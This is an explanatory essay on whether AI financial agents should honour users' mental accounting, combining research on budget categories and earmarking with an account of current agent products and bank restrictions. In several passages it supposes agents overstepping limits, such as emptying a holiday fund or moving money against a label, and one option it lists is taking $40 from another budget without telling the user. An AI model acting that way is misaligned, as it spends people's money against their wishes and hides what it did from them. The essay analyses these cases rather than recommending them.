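# Should AI financial agents respect or override their users' mental accounting?

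## What is mental accounting, and why must an AI financial agent take a position on it?

Mental accounting means sorting money into categories by its source or purpose and treating those categories as not interchangeable. A family might keep the rent money apart from the holiday money, or someone might spend a birthday cheque on a dinner they would never buy out of wages. Standard economics, by contrast, treats money as fungible, meaning that any dollar can replace any other, whatever its source or label.

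This used to be a question only about people. It is now also a design question, because companies sell AI financial agents, which are AI systems that can pay, transfer, buy and invest with a person's money as well as give advice. When such an agent finds labeled money, it has to treat the label as binding, ignore it, or do something in between. Economists have studied mental accounting for about forty years, but consumer agents that can pay for things are a few months old, so there is little research on the two together.

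### Labels on money

The idea goes back to Richard Thaler's *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), which combined economics and cognitive psychology in a model of the consumer. The psychology came from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, rather than as a change in their total wealth, and feel a loss more than an equal gain. Thaler added "transaction utility", roughly the pleasure of getting a good deal, and an account of how households budget. The budgeting matters most for an agent. A household that measures its food spending against a food budget will feel $40 over the limit as a loss, even if $40 is trivial compared with its total wealth.

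Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, retells Thaler's best-known illustration. An airline lost the salmon that two couples had caught on a fishing trip and paid them $300. The couples spent $225 of it on the fanciest restaurant dinner of their lives. "Money is not supposed to have labels attached to it," Thaler wrote, but the couples had labelled this money "windfall gain" and "food". Thaler's point was that a pay rise of $150 a year for each couple would not have led to that dinner, even though it would have been worth more to them over time.

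Fungibility is defined precisely enough to test. If a household treats its money as fungible, its spending on food depends on its total resources, prices and its tastes, so moving $100 from its savings account to its current account should not change what it buys. Under mental accounting, the transfer may change what it buys, because the household compares the price of food with its food money rather than with all its money. Real households do depart from fungibility, in some settings by a lot.

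In a later survey, *Mental Accounting Matters* (1999), Thaler observed that people label money at three levels: income, spending and wealth. An agent will encounter categories of all three kinds.

People may categorize money by its source, such as wages, a bonus, a tax refund, or a gift, and some of these labels make them more willing to spend it. The St. Louis Fed's *How Mental Accounting Shapes Our Financial Choices*, a teaching essay from April 2026, compares twenty dollars from a birthday card with twenty dollars from a part-time job. Both buy the same things, yet the gift feels easier to spend. Similarly, many people treat a tax refund as a bonus, although it is their own overpayment returned.

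Budgets for particular purposes mostly restrict spending. A grocery budget sets a ceiling for a period, usually a month, and resets when the period ends. A savings goal such as a holiday fund is closer to a floor, since it is meant to ensure that a certain sum is available on a certain date. Both are earmarks, labels that reserve money for one purpose without legally restricting it. The owner can spend earmarked money on something else at any time, and an agent with enough access to the account could do so just as easily.

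The harm from ignoring a label depends on the kind of label. If an agent puts a bonus towards the electricity bill, the user may be a little disappointed. If it goes $40 over the grocery budget, the user has $40 less for something else and may have lost track of what they spend on food. If it empties the holiday fund, the user may be unable to take the holiday. The kinds also overlap. When someone pays a bonus into the holiday fund, the same dollars carry two labels that imply different uses.

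### One household, two agents

Suppose a household has $3,000 in a holiday fund that earns 4% a year and $3,000 of credit card debt at 22%. It also budgets $600 a month for groceries, of which $80 is left, and a $120 shop is due.

An agent that treats money as fungible sees one pool of money and one debt. Over a year, the debt costs $660 in interest and the fund earns $120, so keeping both costs the household $540 if the balances stay level. Economists use the term coholding for keeping low-interest savings while carrying high-interest debt. The agent would empty the fund to pay off the card. The household could later charge the holiday to the card. It would then have no fund and $3,000 of debt, as it would have had anyway, but it would have saved the interest in between. The agent would also buy the full $120 of groceries regardless of the $80, because it considers only whether the household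 wants the food more than whatever else the money could buy, and which account is the cheapest to pay from.

An agent that honours the categories leaves the $3,000 where it is and pays down the card from income the household has not set aside for anything else. At the supermarket it buys $80 worth of food and holds the rest of the list until the new month, or it stops and asks the household what to do. Even this agent has to interpret the categories, because people rarely write down whether a $600 budget means "never spend more than this" or "let me know when I'm about to".

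There is a case for each agent. The St. Louis Fed's essay supports the first agent on debt, at least for someone with a tax refund, where it says paying off a high-interest card would usually be the best financial decision. But the argument for charging the holiday to the card works only if the card stays clear until then. Perhaps the household built the fund because it knows it would run up the balance again. In that case it could reach the summer with the debt back at $3,000, nothing in the fund and no holiday. The essay also does not tell readers to give up their mental categories, only to use them "wisely".

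"Respect" and "override" are the two ends of a range. To override a category, in the sense that matters here, is to move or spend money against it because the agent judges that the user will be better off. Plenty of behaviour falls short of that without being plain obedience. Faced with the $40 gap in the grocery money, an agent could:

- buy $80 of food and leave it there;
- buy $80 of food and point out that the list ran over;
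- ask whether it may take $40 from the restaurant budget;
- take the $40, report it at once and offer to reverse it;
- take the $40 and say nothing.

An agent has just as many options between respecting and overriding the holiday fund. It could mention the $540 once and then drop the subject, bring it up every month, or propose putting half the fund towards the card. It can defer to the user more in one category than in the other.

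### Why acting is harder than advising

A human adviser, or a chatbot that only answers questions, can set out the $540 and stop. The household may agree, do nothing, and keep its categories. But an agent told to buy the groceries must take the $120 from some account, and the purchase will either fit the budget or exceed it. Leaving things alone is also a position, because interest keeps accruing on the card. So the agent will have a policy on mental accounting even if its designer never thought about it.

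An agent that moves money itself also removes a step that used to protect the label. A person who raids the holiday fund has to open the banking app, read the words "holiday fund" and move the money anyway. The St. Louis Fed's essay describes a related effect, the "pain of paying", in which handing over cash feels like a loss and a card dulls the feeling because the money does not leave the account right away. An agent paying in the background plausibly dulls it further, though this is a guess. If so, users would rely more on their categories to restrain their spending, just as those categories became easier to bypass.

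Then there is the matter of what an agent can see. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, customers of three American banks (Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America) keep roughly $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing. Much of it stays put because customers seldom shop around for a better rate, and an agent could do the shopping for them. Some of that money is surely there out of inertia. Some of it may also be next month's rent, or an emergency fund that its owner likes to have in plain view. On a list of balances the two look identical. An adviser who confuses them makes a bad suggestion, and the customer says no. An agent who confuses them moves the money. (Moving it need not destroy the label, if something keeps a record of what the money was for, but somebody has to build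 that record.)

### What consumer products can do now

As of early December 2026, the leading consumer agents can read much of a person's financial information, buy things with permission, and trade on at least one brokerage. The most contested ability is transferring money out of bank accounts.

In May, OpenAI announced in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that American subscribers to its Pro plan could link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. It extended this to the cheaper Plus plan in June. ChatGPT can see users' balances, transactions, investments and debts. Quartz reported that access was read-only at launch, so ChatGPT could not move money.

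ChatGPT can save what users tell it about their plans as "financial memories". One of OpenAI's examples is a user who is saving to buy a car early next year, which is a savings goal that an agent could later consult. ChatGPT also does some of the mental accounting itself. In the sample conversation that OpenAI published, a user asks for help saving a little more, and ChatGPT sorts their past spending into categories and proposes limits of $450 a month for dining and $300 for shopping. The user might adopt those limits, and a later agent would find them on file with no sign of whether the user cares about them or merely clicked through. OpenAI also says in the announcement that it wants ChatGPT to go from answering questions to helping people take action.

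Meta went further in September with Muse, a general personal agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the agent keeps working after the user closes the app and pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. It checks with the user before a purchase and keeps a full record of what it has done. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* explains that a separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet, lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential. Meta also advertises that Muse can act on details a person "only mentioned once". A passing remark about a holiday fund might therefore be enough for Muse to protect it, but a passing complaint about card interest might be enough for Muse to start planning to pay off the card with that fund.

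OpenAI's agents became able to make payments on November 13 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The feature launched first for Pro subscribers in the United States, through the company's always-on agents, called "dots". Every purchase needs a security check. The user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a method such as a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

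Investing has moved faster. At the end of September, the brokerage app Robinhood began rolling out trading agents to millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Users create agents in the app that then trade on their own, according to *Agentic Trading* (2026) in the German trade publication IT Finanzmagazin.

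Within one week in October, by contrast, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside AI agents may not move customers' money, though authorised services may still read balances. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and that it is working with the companies that make agents so that customers do not lose track of money an agent has moved. The banks also have their own interest in the ban, since they have told regulators that agents could shift idle deposits into products that pay more. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes customers who get around the ban by giving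 an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms.

The example household could already face half of this problem. ChatGPT's finance tools could identify both the fund and the debt and point out the $540, but an outside agent that moved the $3,000 would break the rules at these four banks. Muse or a dot, however, could do the $120 grocery shop today at a store that accepts agents, once someone in the household approves it. The approval Steele describes covers the items, the total and the card, so that person could approve the purchase without remembering that the budget has $80 left. If they choose the card with the $3,000 debt, the purchase adds to that debt.

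Users may not always approve every purchase an agent makes. Visa was already arguing in June for agents that shop and pay without approval, according to the headline of *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026). OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set parameters, such as spending limits, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report. "Categories" probably means types of purchase, but a user who allows an agent to spend up to $600 a month on groceries has still turned a grocery budget into a permission, and the agent would need fresh approval to spend the extra $40.

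## Do people really treat money as non-interchangeable, and how strongly?

People do treat money as not fully interchangeable, but the effect is usually partial. In the most detailed field study so far, American households that received an extra dollar of food benefits spent 50 to 60 cents more on food. They would have spent about 10 cents more if they had treated the benefit like any other income, and the whole dollar if they had kept it strictly for extra food. The size of the effect matters to an agent as much as its existence, because a user who only partly sticks to a budget category wants something different from one who would never break it.

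### The lost theatre ticket

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic test in 1981. They asked 383 people to imagine one of two situations. In the first, you arrive at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket and find that you have lost a $10 note. In the second, you have already bought the ticket and lost it. Either way you are $10 worse off and seeing the play will cost another $10, so someone who treats money as interchangeable should make the same choice in both. Yet 88% said they would buy a ticket after losing the note, and only 46% said they would buy another after losing the ticket. The usual explanation is that people charge a second ticket to the same mental account as the first, so the play seems to cost $20, but they don't count the lost note against the play.

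In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman repeated this problem and 16 others from Thaler's 1999 survey. It was a registered replication: reviewers approved the method and analysis before anyone collected data, so the researchers could not adjust either to suit the results. They recruited 1,007 Americans online and gave each of them about half the problems, for roughly 500 answers per problem. This time 90% would buy after losing the note and 77% after losing the ticket. The effect appeared again, but the gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 13. If nobody would buy after losing the ticket but not after losing the note, the kind of loss changes the decision of about 13 people in 100.

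Li and Feldman found support for 11 of the 17 problems, mixed support for 3 and none for the other 3. Chambers, who handled the peer review, concluded in *Mental accounting under the microscope* (2025) that the phenomena broadly replicate but depend more on context than earlier work implied.

Two of the three failed replications concern gambling after a win or a loss. Thaler had reported a "house money" effect, in which people who have just won take more risks, as gamblers do with a casino's money. In his study, 70% of business students who had just won $30 would accept a coin flip to win or lose $9. Only 28% of Li and Feldman's participants would, when asked to imagine the win. Fewer still, 17%, would take the bet after imagining a $30 loss, so the effect may still run in the same direction. Thaler had also reported that people who are $30 down will gamble for a chance to break even, with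 60% preferring a one-in-three chance of $30 to a sure $10. In the replication, 24% did. These results matter more for an agent that trades than for one that pays bills. A trading agent has little reason to assume that its user wants to take more risks with last month's gains.

The remaining failure may have more to do with inflation. In the original study, 68% of people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so for a $125 one. In the replication, only 11% would make the drive for the cheap calculator and 7% for the expensive one. Li and Feldman suggested that the drive may now cost more than the $5 it saves. Barnabas Szaszi, whose review Chambers published with the decision, found this plausible enough that he would not have counted the result as a failed replication.

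### When the entertainment money runs out

The mixed result closest to what an agent deals with comes from Li and Feldman's adaptation of a study by Chip Heath and Jack Soll. Heath and Soll proposed in 1996 that people set a budget for a category, charge purchases against it, and resist buying more of the same kind of thing once the budget runs low. Li and Feldman asked participants whether they would buy a $25 theatre ticket after various events earlier in the week. The events involved $20 for half the participants and $50 for the other half.

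| Earlier in the week | Would buy the theatre ticket ($20 event) | Would buy the theatre ticket ($50 event) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gave them a dinner | 85% | 83% |
| They paid for a dinner | 55% | 40% |
| Someone gave them a sports ticket | 80% | 78% |
| They paid for a sports ticket | 41% | 28% |
| They paid for a flu jab | 43% | 30% |

The free dinner and the free sports ticket help separate the effect of spending money from the effect of having already had a treat. A person who has been to a game this week may not feel like another night out, whoever paid. That effect is small, since about four in five people would still go to the theatre after a free game, but paying for the game has a large effect.

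What people paid for matters much less than whether they paid. With the $50 events, paying for the sports ticket rather than receiving it as a gift cut theatre-going by 50 points, while paying for the dinner cut it by 43. The 7-point difference is roughly what could be attributed to sport and theatre both counting as entertainment. With the $20 events, the difference is 9 points. Paying for a flu jab, which isn't entertainment, put people off the theatre almost exactly as much as paying for a sports ticket did.

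Many people may keep one broad account for the week's spending, with finer categories inside it that limit spending less strongly. If so, an agent that enforces each small category to the dollar but ignores the week's total would have its priorities backwards. However, this is an inference from one set of imagined purchases, and the participants had no real budget to exhaust.

These answers also all came from Americans. Priolo, Stablum and colleagues (2026), in *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries*, tested 5,589 people and found the expected effect in 133 of 147 tests. When they pooled the countries, every scenario replicated. They also found signs that the effects are weaker in lower-income countries. The existence of mental accounting is therefore about as secure as findings in this field get, but measuring how strongly it affects real spending requires observing what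 people spend.

### Food benefits that ought to work like cash

*How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) provides the best evidence on real spending. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, gives low-income American households a monthly sum on a card they can use only for groceries, but for most recipients this restriction should make no difference.

Suppose a household has cash income y and food benefits b, and spends f on food. It pays cash only for the food that the benefits don't cover, so it has y − max(0, f − b) left for everything else. If f is greater than b, this simplifies to y + b − f, which is what the household would have left if the government had given it b in cash. *How do American families spend food benefits?*, Hastings and Shapiro's summary of their own work in Microeconomic Insights, gives the example of a household that spends $350 a month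 on groceries and starts to receive $200 in benefits. It could raise its grocery spending to $550, or keep spending $350 and use the $200 of cash this frees for anything it likes. Going by how poorer households respond to extra income, a $200 cash grant would raise grocery spending to about $370, and the benefits should do the same if the household treats money as interchangeable.

Hastings and Shapiro studied purchases made from 2006 to 2012 by nearly half a million regular customers of one grocery chain. They used the method of payment to identify when a household began using SNAP, and focused on 24,456 households that went at least six months without it and then at least six months with it. Normal food spending exceeded the benefit for 94% of the households that ever used SNAP, so the cash argument applies to nearly all of them.

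The difficulty is that people join SNAP when something in their lives has changed, such as a lost job or a new baby, and this could alter their food spending by itself. So Hastings and Shapiro looked for the effect in three different places:

- **Joining the program.** Benefits went from nothing to about $200 a month, and spending on eligible food rose by about $110. Spending on other goods in the shop rose by about $5. Food spending had barely moved in the months before, which makes a change in circumstances an unlikely cause.
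- **Dropping out on schedule.** States certify households for fixed periods, often multiples of six months, and many lose their benefits when a period ends. Earnings change by similar amounts whether or not a quarter contains one of these dates. In the months when benefits fell by an extra $12 or so on average, food spending fell by an extra $6 to $7.
- **Changes in the law.** Congress raised benefits in October 2008 and April 2009. Food spending by likely recipients rose by 53 cents per extra dollar.

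All three give an estimate between 50 and 60 cents in the dollar. To compare this with how the same households respond to changes in cash, Hastings and Shapiro used swings in the price of petrol, which affect how much cash a household has left but not its SNAP benefits. In 2007, fuel bills rose by almost $100 a month for the quarter of households that bought the most fuel. Their grocery spending did not visibly drop, though it would have fallen by about $50 a month if they had cut food by 50 cents for each lost dollar. Hastings and Shapiro could rule out a response to cash above 10 cents in the dollar.

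As they acknowledge, if people keep a mental account for petrol, paying more for it is not quite the same as losing cash. But other researchers, using other methods, have estimated low-income households' response to cash at between 3 and 17 cents, so the gap does not depend on the petrol comparison.

They also ran a stricter test, which does not assume that every household responds to income in the same way. They modeled food spending as some function of a household's total resources plus γ times the benefit. If money is fungible, only the total matters and γ is zero. Their estimates of γ ranged from 0.58 to 0.88, depending on how much they let households differ, and they confidently rejected zero each time.

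The data cover a single chain, so they would overstate the rise in food spending if people moved their shopping to this chain when they joined SNAP. Hastings and Shapiro calculated that, for the results to be consistent with fungibility, the chain's share of a household's grocery spending would have to rise by about 15 percentage points. Separate data on shoppers who use a grocery store as their main shop suggest a rise of about 1 point. Some other estimates are lower. A study of the original food stamp rollout found an increase in food spending of 16 to 32 cents per dollar of benefits, but was too imprecise to reject fungibility, and a study of a 2013 benefit cut found 30 cents. The estimate of 50 to 60 cents is the most precise, but it may be too high for other times and places.

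Hastings and Shapiro fitted a model in which a household dislikes spending less on food than a target, which is its usual share of cash income plus the whole benefit. On their estimate, a household would give up 0.84% of a month's consumption to avoid being $100 further from that target, or about $21 if it spends $2,500 a month. They set the strength of this dislike so that the model would reproduce the spending they had observed, so the $21 restates their finding in other units and is not extra evidence for it. It is still a useful order of magnitude for how much households in the model mind missing the target.

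Bargain hunting provides a more independent test of the model. After households began receiving SNAP benefits, they bought fewer store-brand products and redeemed fewer coupons, and the change was concentrated in the foods that SNAP covers. If they were bargain hunting less only because they were richer, the drop should have been just as large for items like soap. People seem to value a dollar saved on food less when they have plenty of food money, which is hard to explain if they treat all dollars as interchangeable.

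### When only the label separates the money

Unlike the holiday fund, food benefits are legally restricted, so cases where only a name sets the money apart are more informative for an agent.

The British government's Winter Fuel Payment goes to older people as ordinary cash, which they may spend on anything. Timothy Beatty and co-authors studied it in 2014 to see whether the name alone leads recipients to spend more of the money on heating. Microeconomic Insights lists their work, together with a field experiment on labelled cash transfers in Morocco, among the studies that support mental accounting. The payment is closer to a user's own earmark than SNAP is, although the government chose the label. A label that people choose for their own savings might influence them more, or it might influence them less because they can also remove it.

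*Fungibility and Consumer Choice* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2013) examines how drivers respond when petrol prices rise. The rise makes them slightly poorer, so a small shift from premium to regular would make sense. But they should economise just as much after losing the same sum in some other way. Drivers in fact switched grades far more readily than the lost income could explain, as though they were protecting a petrol budget. An agent that looked for declared categories would miss this behaviour, because people can act this way without ever labelling money for petrol.

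### How people budget in practice

*How consumers budget* (Zhang, Sussman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 3,826 American adults, designed to be nationally representative. It found that 66% currently keep a budget, and over 90% of those divide it into categories. The most common reason for budgeting, chosen by nearly three-quarters of budgeters, was to avoid spending more than they earn. Budgeting was slightly more common among households with incomes above $70,000 (67%) than among those below $20,000 (63%), so it is not just a habit of the poor.

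Budget categories vary widely in detail. When shown six sample budgets, 12% of budgeters said theirs most resembled the coarsest, which separates only necessities from everything else. About 23% picked the finest, which has a dozen named categories, including internet, exercise and films. When Zhang and colleagues asked what budget people thought they *should* keep, the answers shifted slightly towards more detail but varied just as much.

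Bartels and Fei add that people's categories resemble a tree, in which broad branches divide into narrower ones. This suggests that an agent could treat some categories as closer together than others. Groceries and restaurants probably share the "food" branch, so if the example household needs $40 more for groceries, taking it from the restaurant budget may feel like a small adjustment. Taking it from the holiday fund may feel like a larger one, because that fund is on a different branch. Nobody seems to have tested whether users would judge an agent's transfers this way, but it is a better first guess than treating all categories as equally distant.

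Zhang and colleagues also asked what people would do if their spending or earnings differed from what they had budgeted for. More than 87% of budgeters said they would respond to overspending in one category, for example by raising the limit, cutting another category or working more. If they spent less than their overall budget, 64% would change nothing. After a week or month of unusually high earnings, 55% would change nothing, and another 23% would keep the same budget but informally let themselves spend more.

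So spending limits restrain people, but they sometimes go over and then make up for it. An agent that bought $80 of groceries and refused the last $40 would be stricter than many households are with themselves. An agent that bought the full $120 and did nothing more would not make up for the overspending, as most people say they would. If an agent found $60 unspent at the end of the month, it should not be quick to assume that it may reassign the money. However, these questions were hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more disciplined than they are.

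To study actual behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used data on 194,678 customers of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The data showed which card customers used for each purchase, but not how they intended to budget. Among customers with at least two cards, 11% had a card that they used almost exclusively for one type of purchase (95% or more of its spending), compared with 5% in a general sample of customers. Some of this is due to chance, since people who spread their purchases over more cards are more likely to end up with one that looks specialised. But reward schemes do not seem to explain the pattern, because it also held for debit cards alone. In the American survey, nearly one in five budgeters also said that they use different credit cards for different kinds of expense.

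These people separate their spending categories by using a different card for each. If an agent charges the groceries to whichever card pays the most cashback, it may wreck a system that its user never described to anyone and that doesn't show up in any app's budget.

### What varies from one user to the next

Much of this evidence describes averages, but an agent works for one person. In the survey figures, 66% of American adults say they budget, and a little over 90% of those say they use categories, so about six in ten have categories an agent could respect. A Dutch survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only about a third of people reserve money for different expenses. The surveys asked different questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but an agent can't assume in either country that a given user has a system.

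About 41% of Americans who budget do so informally, for example in their heads. Their categories may matter to them as much as anyone's, but an agent that reads only account names and saved budgets will miss them. Budgeting periods also vary. While 61% budget by the month, more than half of people with weekly pay budget by the week. An agent that assumed monthly budgets would let some users run out of money well before the month ends.

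People also differ in how often they check their budgets. Among budgeters who were certain they could not find $500 in an emergency, 43% check several times a week, compared with 35% of those certain they could. A user with little spare money is therefore more likely to notice when an agent moves $40, and has more to lose if that $40 was meant for something else.

How much the strength of mental accounting varies from person to person is harder to say, because most of the studies were not designed to measure it in individuals. In the ticket problem, each participant saw only one version, so no one knows which of them would have answered the other version differently. Féidhlim McGowan, who reviewed Li and Feldman's paper, suggested counting how many participants behaved like mental accounters on at least five of the paper's nine problems. This would begin to separate people with a general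 tendency from those who responded that way to only one problem.

The food benefit study has the same limitation. Hastings and Shapiro let households differ in how they respond to income, but estimated a single figure for how much more the benefit raises food spending than cash does. An average of 55 cents in the dollar could mean that every household puts about 55 cents into food, or that half put in the full dollar while the other half treat the benefit as cash and put in 10 cents. In the second case, an agent that assumed 55 cents would be wrong about every household.

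## Are budget categories mistakes or useful tools?

Two households can keep the same $600 grocery budget for different reasons. One may be afraid of overspending, while the other may not want to think about food prices every week. If an agent reliably tracked prices, the household avoiding that effort might no longer need the limit, but the one afraid of overspending still would.

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why people divide their money into categories: self-control, limited attention, social meaning and error. Categories are useful tools under all of these explanations except error. Each explanation probably fits some categories, and field experiments show that earmarking can increase people's savings and even their income. But loose earmarks have often worked better than strict ones, and some earmarks have had no effect.

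### Caps that restrain overspending

Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler proposed in 1981 that a person behaves like two people, a planner who cares about the long run and a doer who cares about the present. The planner makes rules in advance to restrain the doer.

This explains why someone might want to force themselves to save, but not why they would divide up the rest of their money. Someone who saves too little could put savings away on payday and spend the rest however they like. *A theory of personal budgeting* (Galperti, 2019) shows when caps on particular goods improve on setting savings aside.

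In Galperti's model, a consumer called Ann divides her income among several goods and savings. The planner values a division at u(c) + v(s), where u(c) is her benefit from this month's consumption and v(s) is her benefit from savings. The doer values it at u(c) + βv(s), where β is less than 1, so the doer undervalues savings, which economists call present bias. The planner can set a floor under savings, a cap on any good, or both, but must do so before learning what the month will be like.

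Galperti imagines that Ann shops for clothes with one friend and tries restaurants with another. To put invented numbers on this, suppose she has $800 to divide. In a month when she sees only the friend she shops with, the planner values a division at

3 ln(clothes) + ln(restaurants) + 4 ln(savings).

The logarithms mean that each extra dollar in a category matters less than the one before, and the best division is in proportion to the weights 3, 1 and 4. But if β is 0.75, savings have a weight of 3 instead of 4 once Ann is in the shop.

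| | Clothes | Restaurants | Savings | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Ann planned | $300 | $100 | $400 | 45.682 |
| What she does without a cap | $343 | $114 | $343 | 45.600 |
| What she does with a $300 cap on clothes | $300 | $125 | $375 | 45.647 |

The cap cuts Ann's spending on clothes by $43. She spends about $11 of that on restaurants, which she hadn't planned to do, and saves the other $32. By her own standard, the cap is worth as much as an extra $4.76 of income that month. Perfect self-control would be worth $8.29, so the cap provides more than half of the possible benefit.

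A savings floor of $400 would do even better this month. But when Ann sees both friends, she has good reason to spend a lot on both goods, so the weights become 3, 3 and 4, and her planned savings fall to $320. If half of all months are like this and she can't tell in advance which ones, the best floor alone is about $356, which is too low for the quiet months and too high for the busy ones. She does better with a $320 floor and a $300 cap on each good, because the floor restrains her in busy months and the caps restrain her in quiet ones. On average this leaves her $1.75 a month short of perfect self-control, compared with about $4 for the $356 floor alone.

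Caps stop helping if present bias is strong enough. With a β of 0.25, Ann would save only $160 in a quiet month if left to herself, so she would run into the $320 floor every month. A cap on clothes could not raise her savings above that floor. It would only shift $60 from clothes to restaurants in a month when she cares more about clothes. Galperti proves that, for goods that can substitute for each other, the best plan always includes caps when present bias is weak enough and consists only of a savings floor when it is strong enough.

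So the people who gain most from category limits may not be the worst overspenders. Galperti cites survey evidence that people with a short-term outlook are less likely to budget, but this may be because they are worse at sticking to one. The model also assumes that Ann keeps to her plan, which is a strong assumption for someone with a self-control problem.

The model also explains why people cap their spending on harmless things like jeans and sports tickets, since a good does not have to be tempting in itself for people to cap it. An agent therefore can't dismiss a cap as pointless just because the purchase it blocks looks reasonable, since almost every purchase will look reasonable in the shop. But an agent might help a user with a severe overspending problem more by protecting the holiday fund than by enforcing the restaurant budget.

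### Totals that save thought

In *Choice Simplification*, Kőszegi and Matějka (2020) derive budgets for people who have no self-control problem. Thinking takes effort for their consumer, so she thinks only about what matters most.

In their simplest example she chooses how much to buy of two goods, y₁ and y₂, which each cost $1. She wants to maximize

(x + x₁)y₁ + (x + x₂)y₂ − y₁²/2 − y₂²/2 − θy₁y₂ − (y₁ + y₂).

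Here x is her usual taste for both goods, x₁ and x₂ are this month's changes in her taste for each, and θ measures how well one good substitutes for the other. The last term is the cost of spending money. Before she chooses, she can find out only one thing: how much she wants one of the goods (x₁ or x₂), how much she wants both together (x₁ + x₂), or which she prefers (x₁ − x₂).

If the goods are substitutes, the most valuable question is which one she prefers. She then buys a total of 2(x − 1)/(1 + θ), which does not depend on this month's tastes, and divides it so that y₁ − y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/(1 − θ).

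Suppose the goods are theatre trips and restaurant meals, with x = 4 and θ = 0.5. Knowing which the consumer prefers is then three times as valuable as knowing how much she wants to go out overall. She goes out four times every month, normally twice to each. If her taste leans towards the theatre by one unit, she goes to three plays and one restaurant. If her taste for both rises by 0.75, five outings would be best, but she still goes out four times because she never considers how much she wants to go out overall. She therefore has an entertainment budget without having decided to restrain herself.

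The theory predicts that people will group goods that can replace each other, which fits the tree of broad and narrow categories that Bartels and Fei describe. It also predicts that people with little money will often spend their whole budget even when spending less would be better, because they think about how to divide the money, not whether to spend it. Some people may set budgets in quantities rather than dollars. Kőszegi and Matějka suggest that a well-off person could limit nights out per month. An agent that converted that limit into dollars would allow the wrong number of nights out whenever prices changed.

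Budgets of this kind can easily go out of date. In *Two-stage Budgeting with Bounded Rationality*, Pretnar, Olivola and Montgomery propose that people may reassess only some of their budgets in each period because reviewing their finances takes mental effort. A $600 grocery limit might therefore reflect last year's prices. If an agent noticed that food had become more expensive and suggested $650, someone who set the limit to save thought would probably be glad, but someone who set it to restrain themselves might prefer that the agent had not brought it up.

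Galperti objects that a wish to save mental effort does not explain why people set budgets that are too strict, as Heath and Soll found they do. People who budget to avoid thinking should set budgets that are too generous about as often as ones that are too strict, while people who fear overspending have a reason to err on the strict side. Both explanations can apply to the same household, and even to the same budget.

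### Money that stands for a relationship

In the early 1920s, Mrs. M told the magazine *Woman's Home Companion* that she kept her household's money in eight little cans labelled groceries, carfare, gas, laundry, rent, tithe, savings and miscellaneous. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer collected the case, which Soman and Cheema quote in *Earmarking and Partitioning*. Most of the cans may have been for self-control or convenience. But the tithe can held money that Mrs. M owed her church, and she would still have owed it if she had become better at budgeting.

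Zelizer argues that people use earmarks to manage their relationships with others. With Nina Bandelj and Fred Wherry, she applied this idea to the story of an economist who needed money for a home renovation. He could borrow at a high interest rate or use the savings in his three-year-old son's education account, which earned little. He knew that using the savings was cheaper, but he couldn't bring himself to do it.

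A psychologist might say that the father felt bad about breaking into a mental account. Bandelj, Wherry and Zelizer say that the fund represents his tie to his son. They compare his situation with that of a mother who gambles away her child's college fund. She has wronged her child as well as overspent from a category, and her husband and friends may hold it against her. The statistician Gelman, who quotes them in *Why they aren't behavioral economists*, thinks they have a point and treats the economic, psychological and sociological explanations as complementary.

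This kind of category gives an agent the strongest reason for caution. Suppose an agent borrowed from the education fund to pay for the renovation and later put everything back with interest. The child would have lost nothing financially, but the father might still feel that he had broken a promise, and his wife might agree. A couple may also have set up the fund together, so that permission from one of them is not enough. An account balance shows none of this. (As one of Gelman's readers pointed out, if the fund is a formal account in the child's name, the father may have no right to the money anyway.)

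### Labels people would disown

A budget category is a mistake, as the term is used here, if it influences a choice that the person would disown on seeing the category's effect. This definition is narrower than the usual one. Investopedia, a finance website that Gelman quotes, calls it "illogical" to keep savings in a jar while paying 20% interest on a credit card. The jar does cost its owner interest, but the owner may know how much and want to keep it anyway.

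The economist with the education fund certainly knew, but he could still be mistaken about whether the fund was serving its purpose. If it earns 2% and he borrows $10,000 at 9% to avoid touching it, he pays $700 a year more than the fund earns on that money. If he instead used the savings, repaid them over time and added the difference, his son would have more for college. Another of Gelman's readers argued that a parent who refuses to use such a fund could have less money when the child needs it. But the son benefits only if the father pays the money back, which again depends on self-control.

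Labels for where money came from are harder to defend than labels for what it is for. Kőszegi and Matějka acknowledge that their model can't explain why people would spend equally available income differently depending on its source. Galperti's model doesn't explain this either, because it doesn't distinguish between sources of Ann's income. A person who spends a tax refund carelessly might well disown the choice when reminded that it was their own money. There are exceptions, such as when a grandmother gives $200 with a winter coat in mind and the recipient feels bound to buy one.

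People also bend their categories when it suits them. Soman and Cheema interviewed a photographer who was saving for a camera by putting cash in a side pocket of her purse. On holiday, she found it very easy to take the money out for souvenirs. An agent watching her could reasonably conclude either that the category didn't matter much to her or that she needed help keeping to it, and it would have to learn more about her to tell which was true. Whether an agent may step in once it is fairly sure of an error is a separate question.

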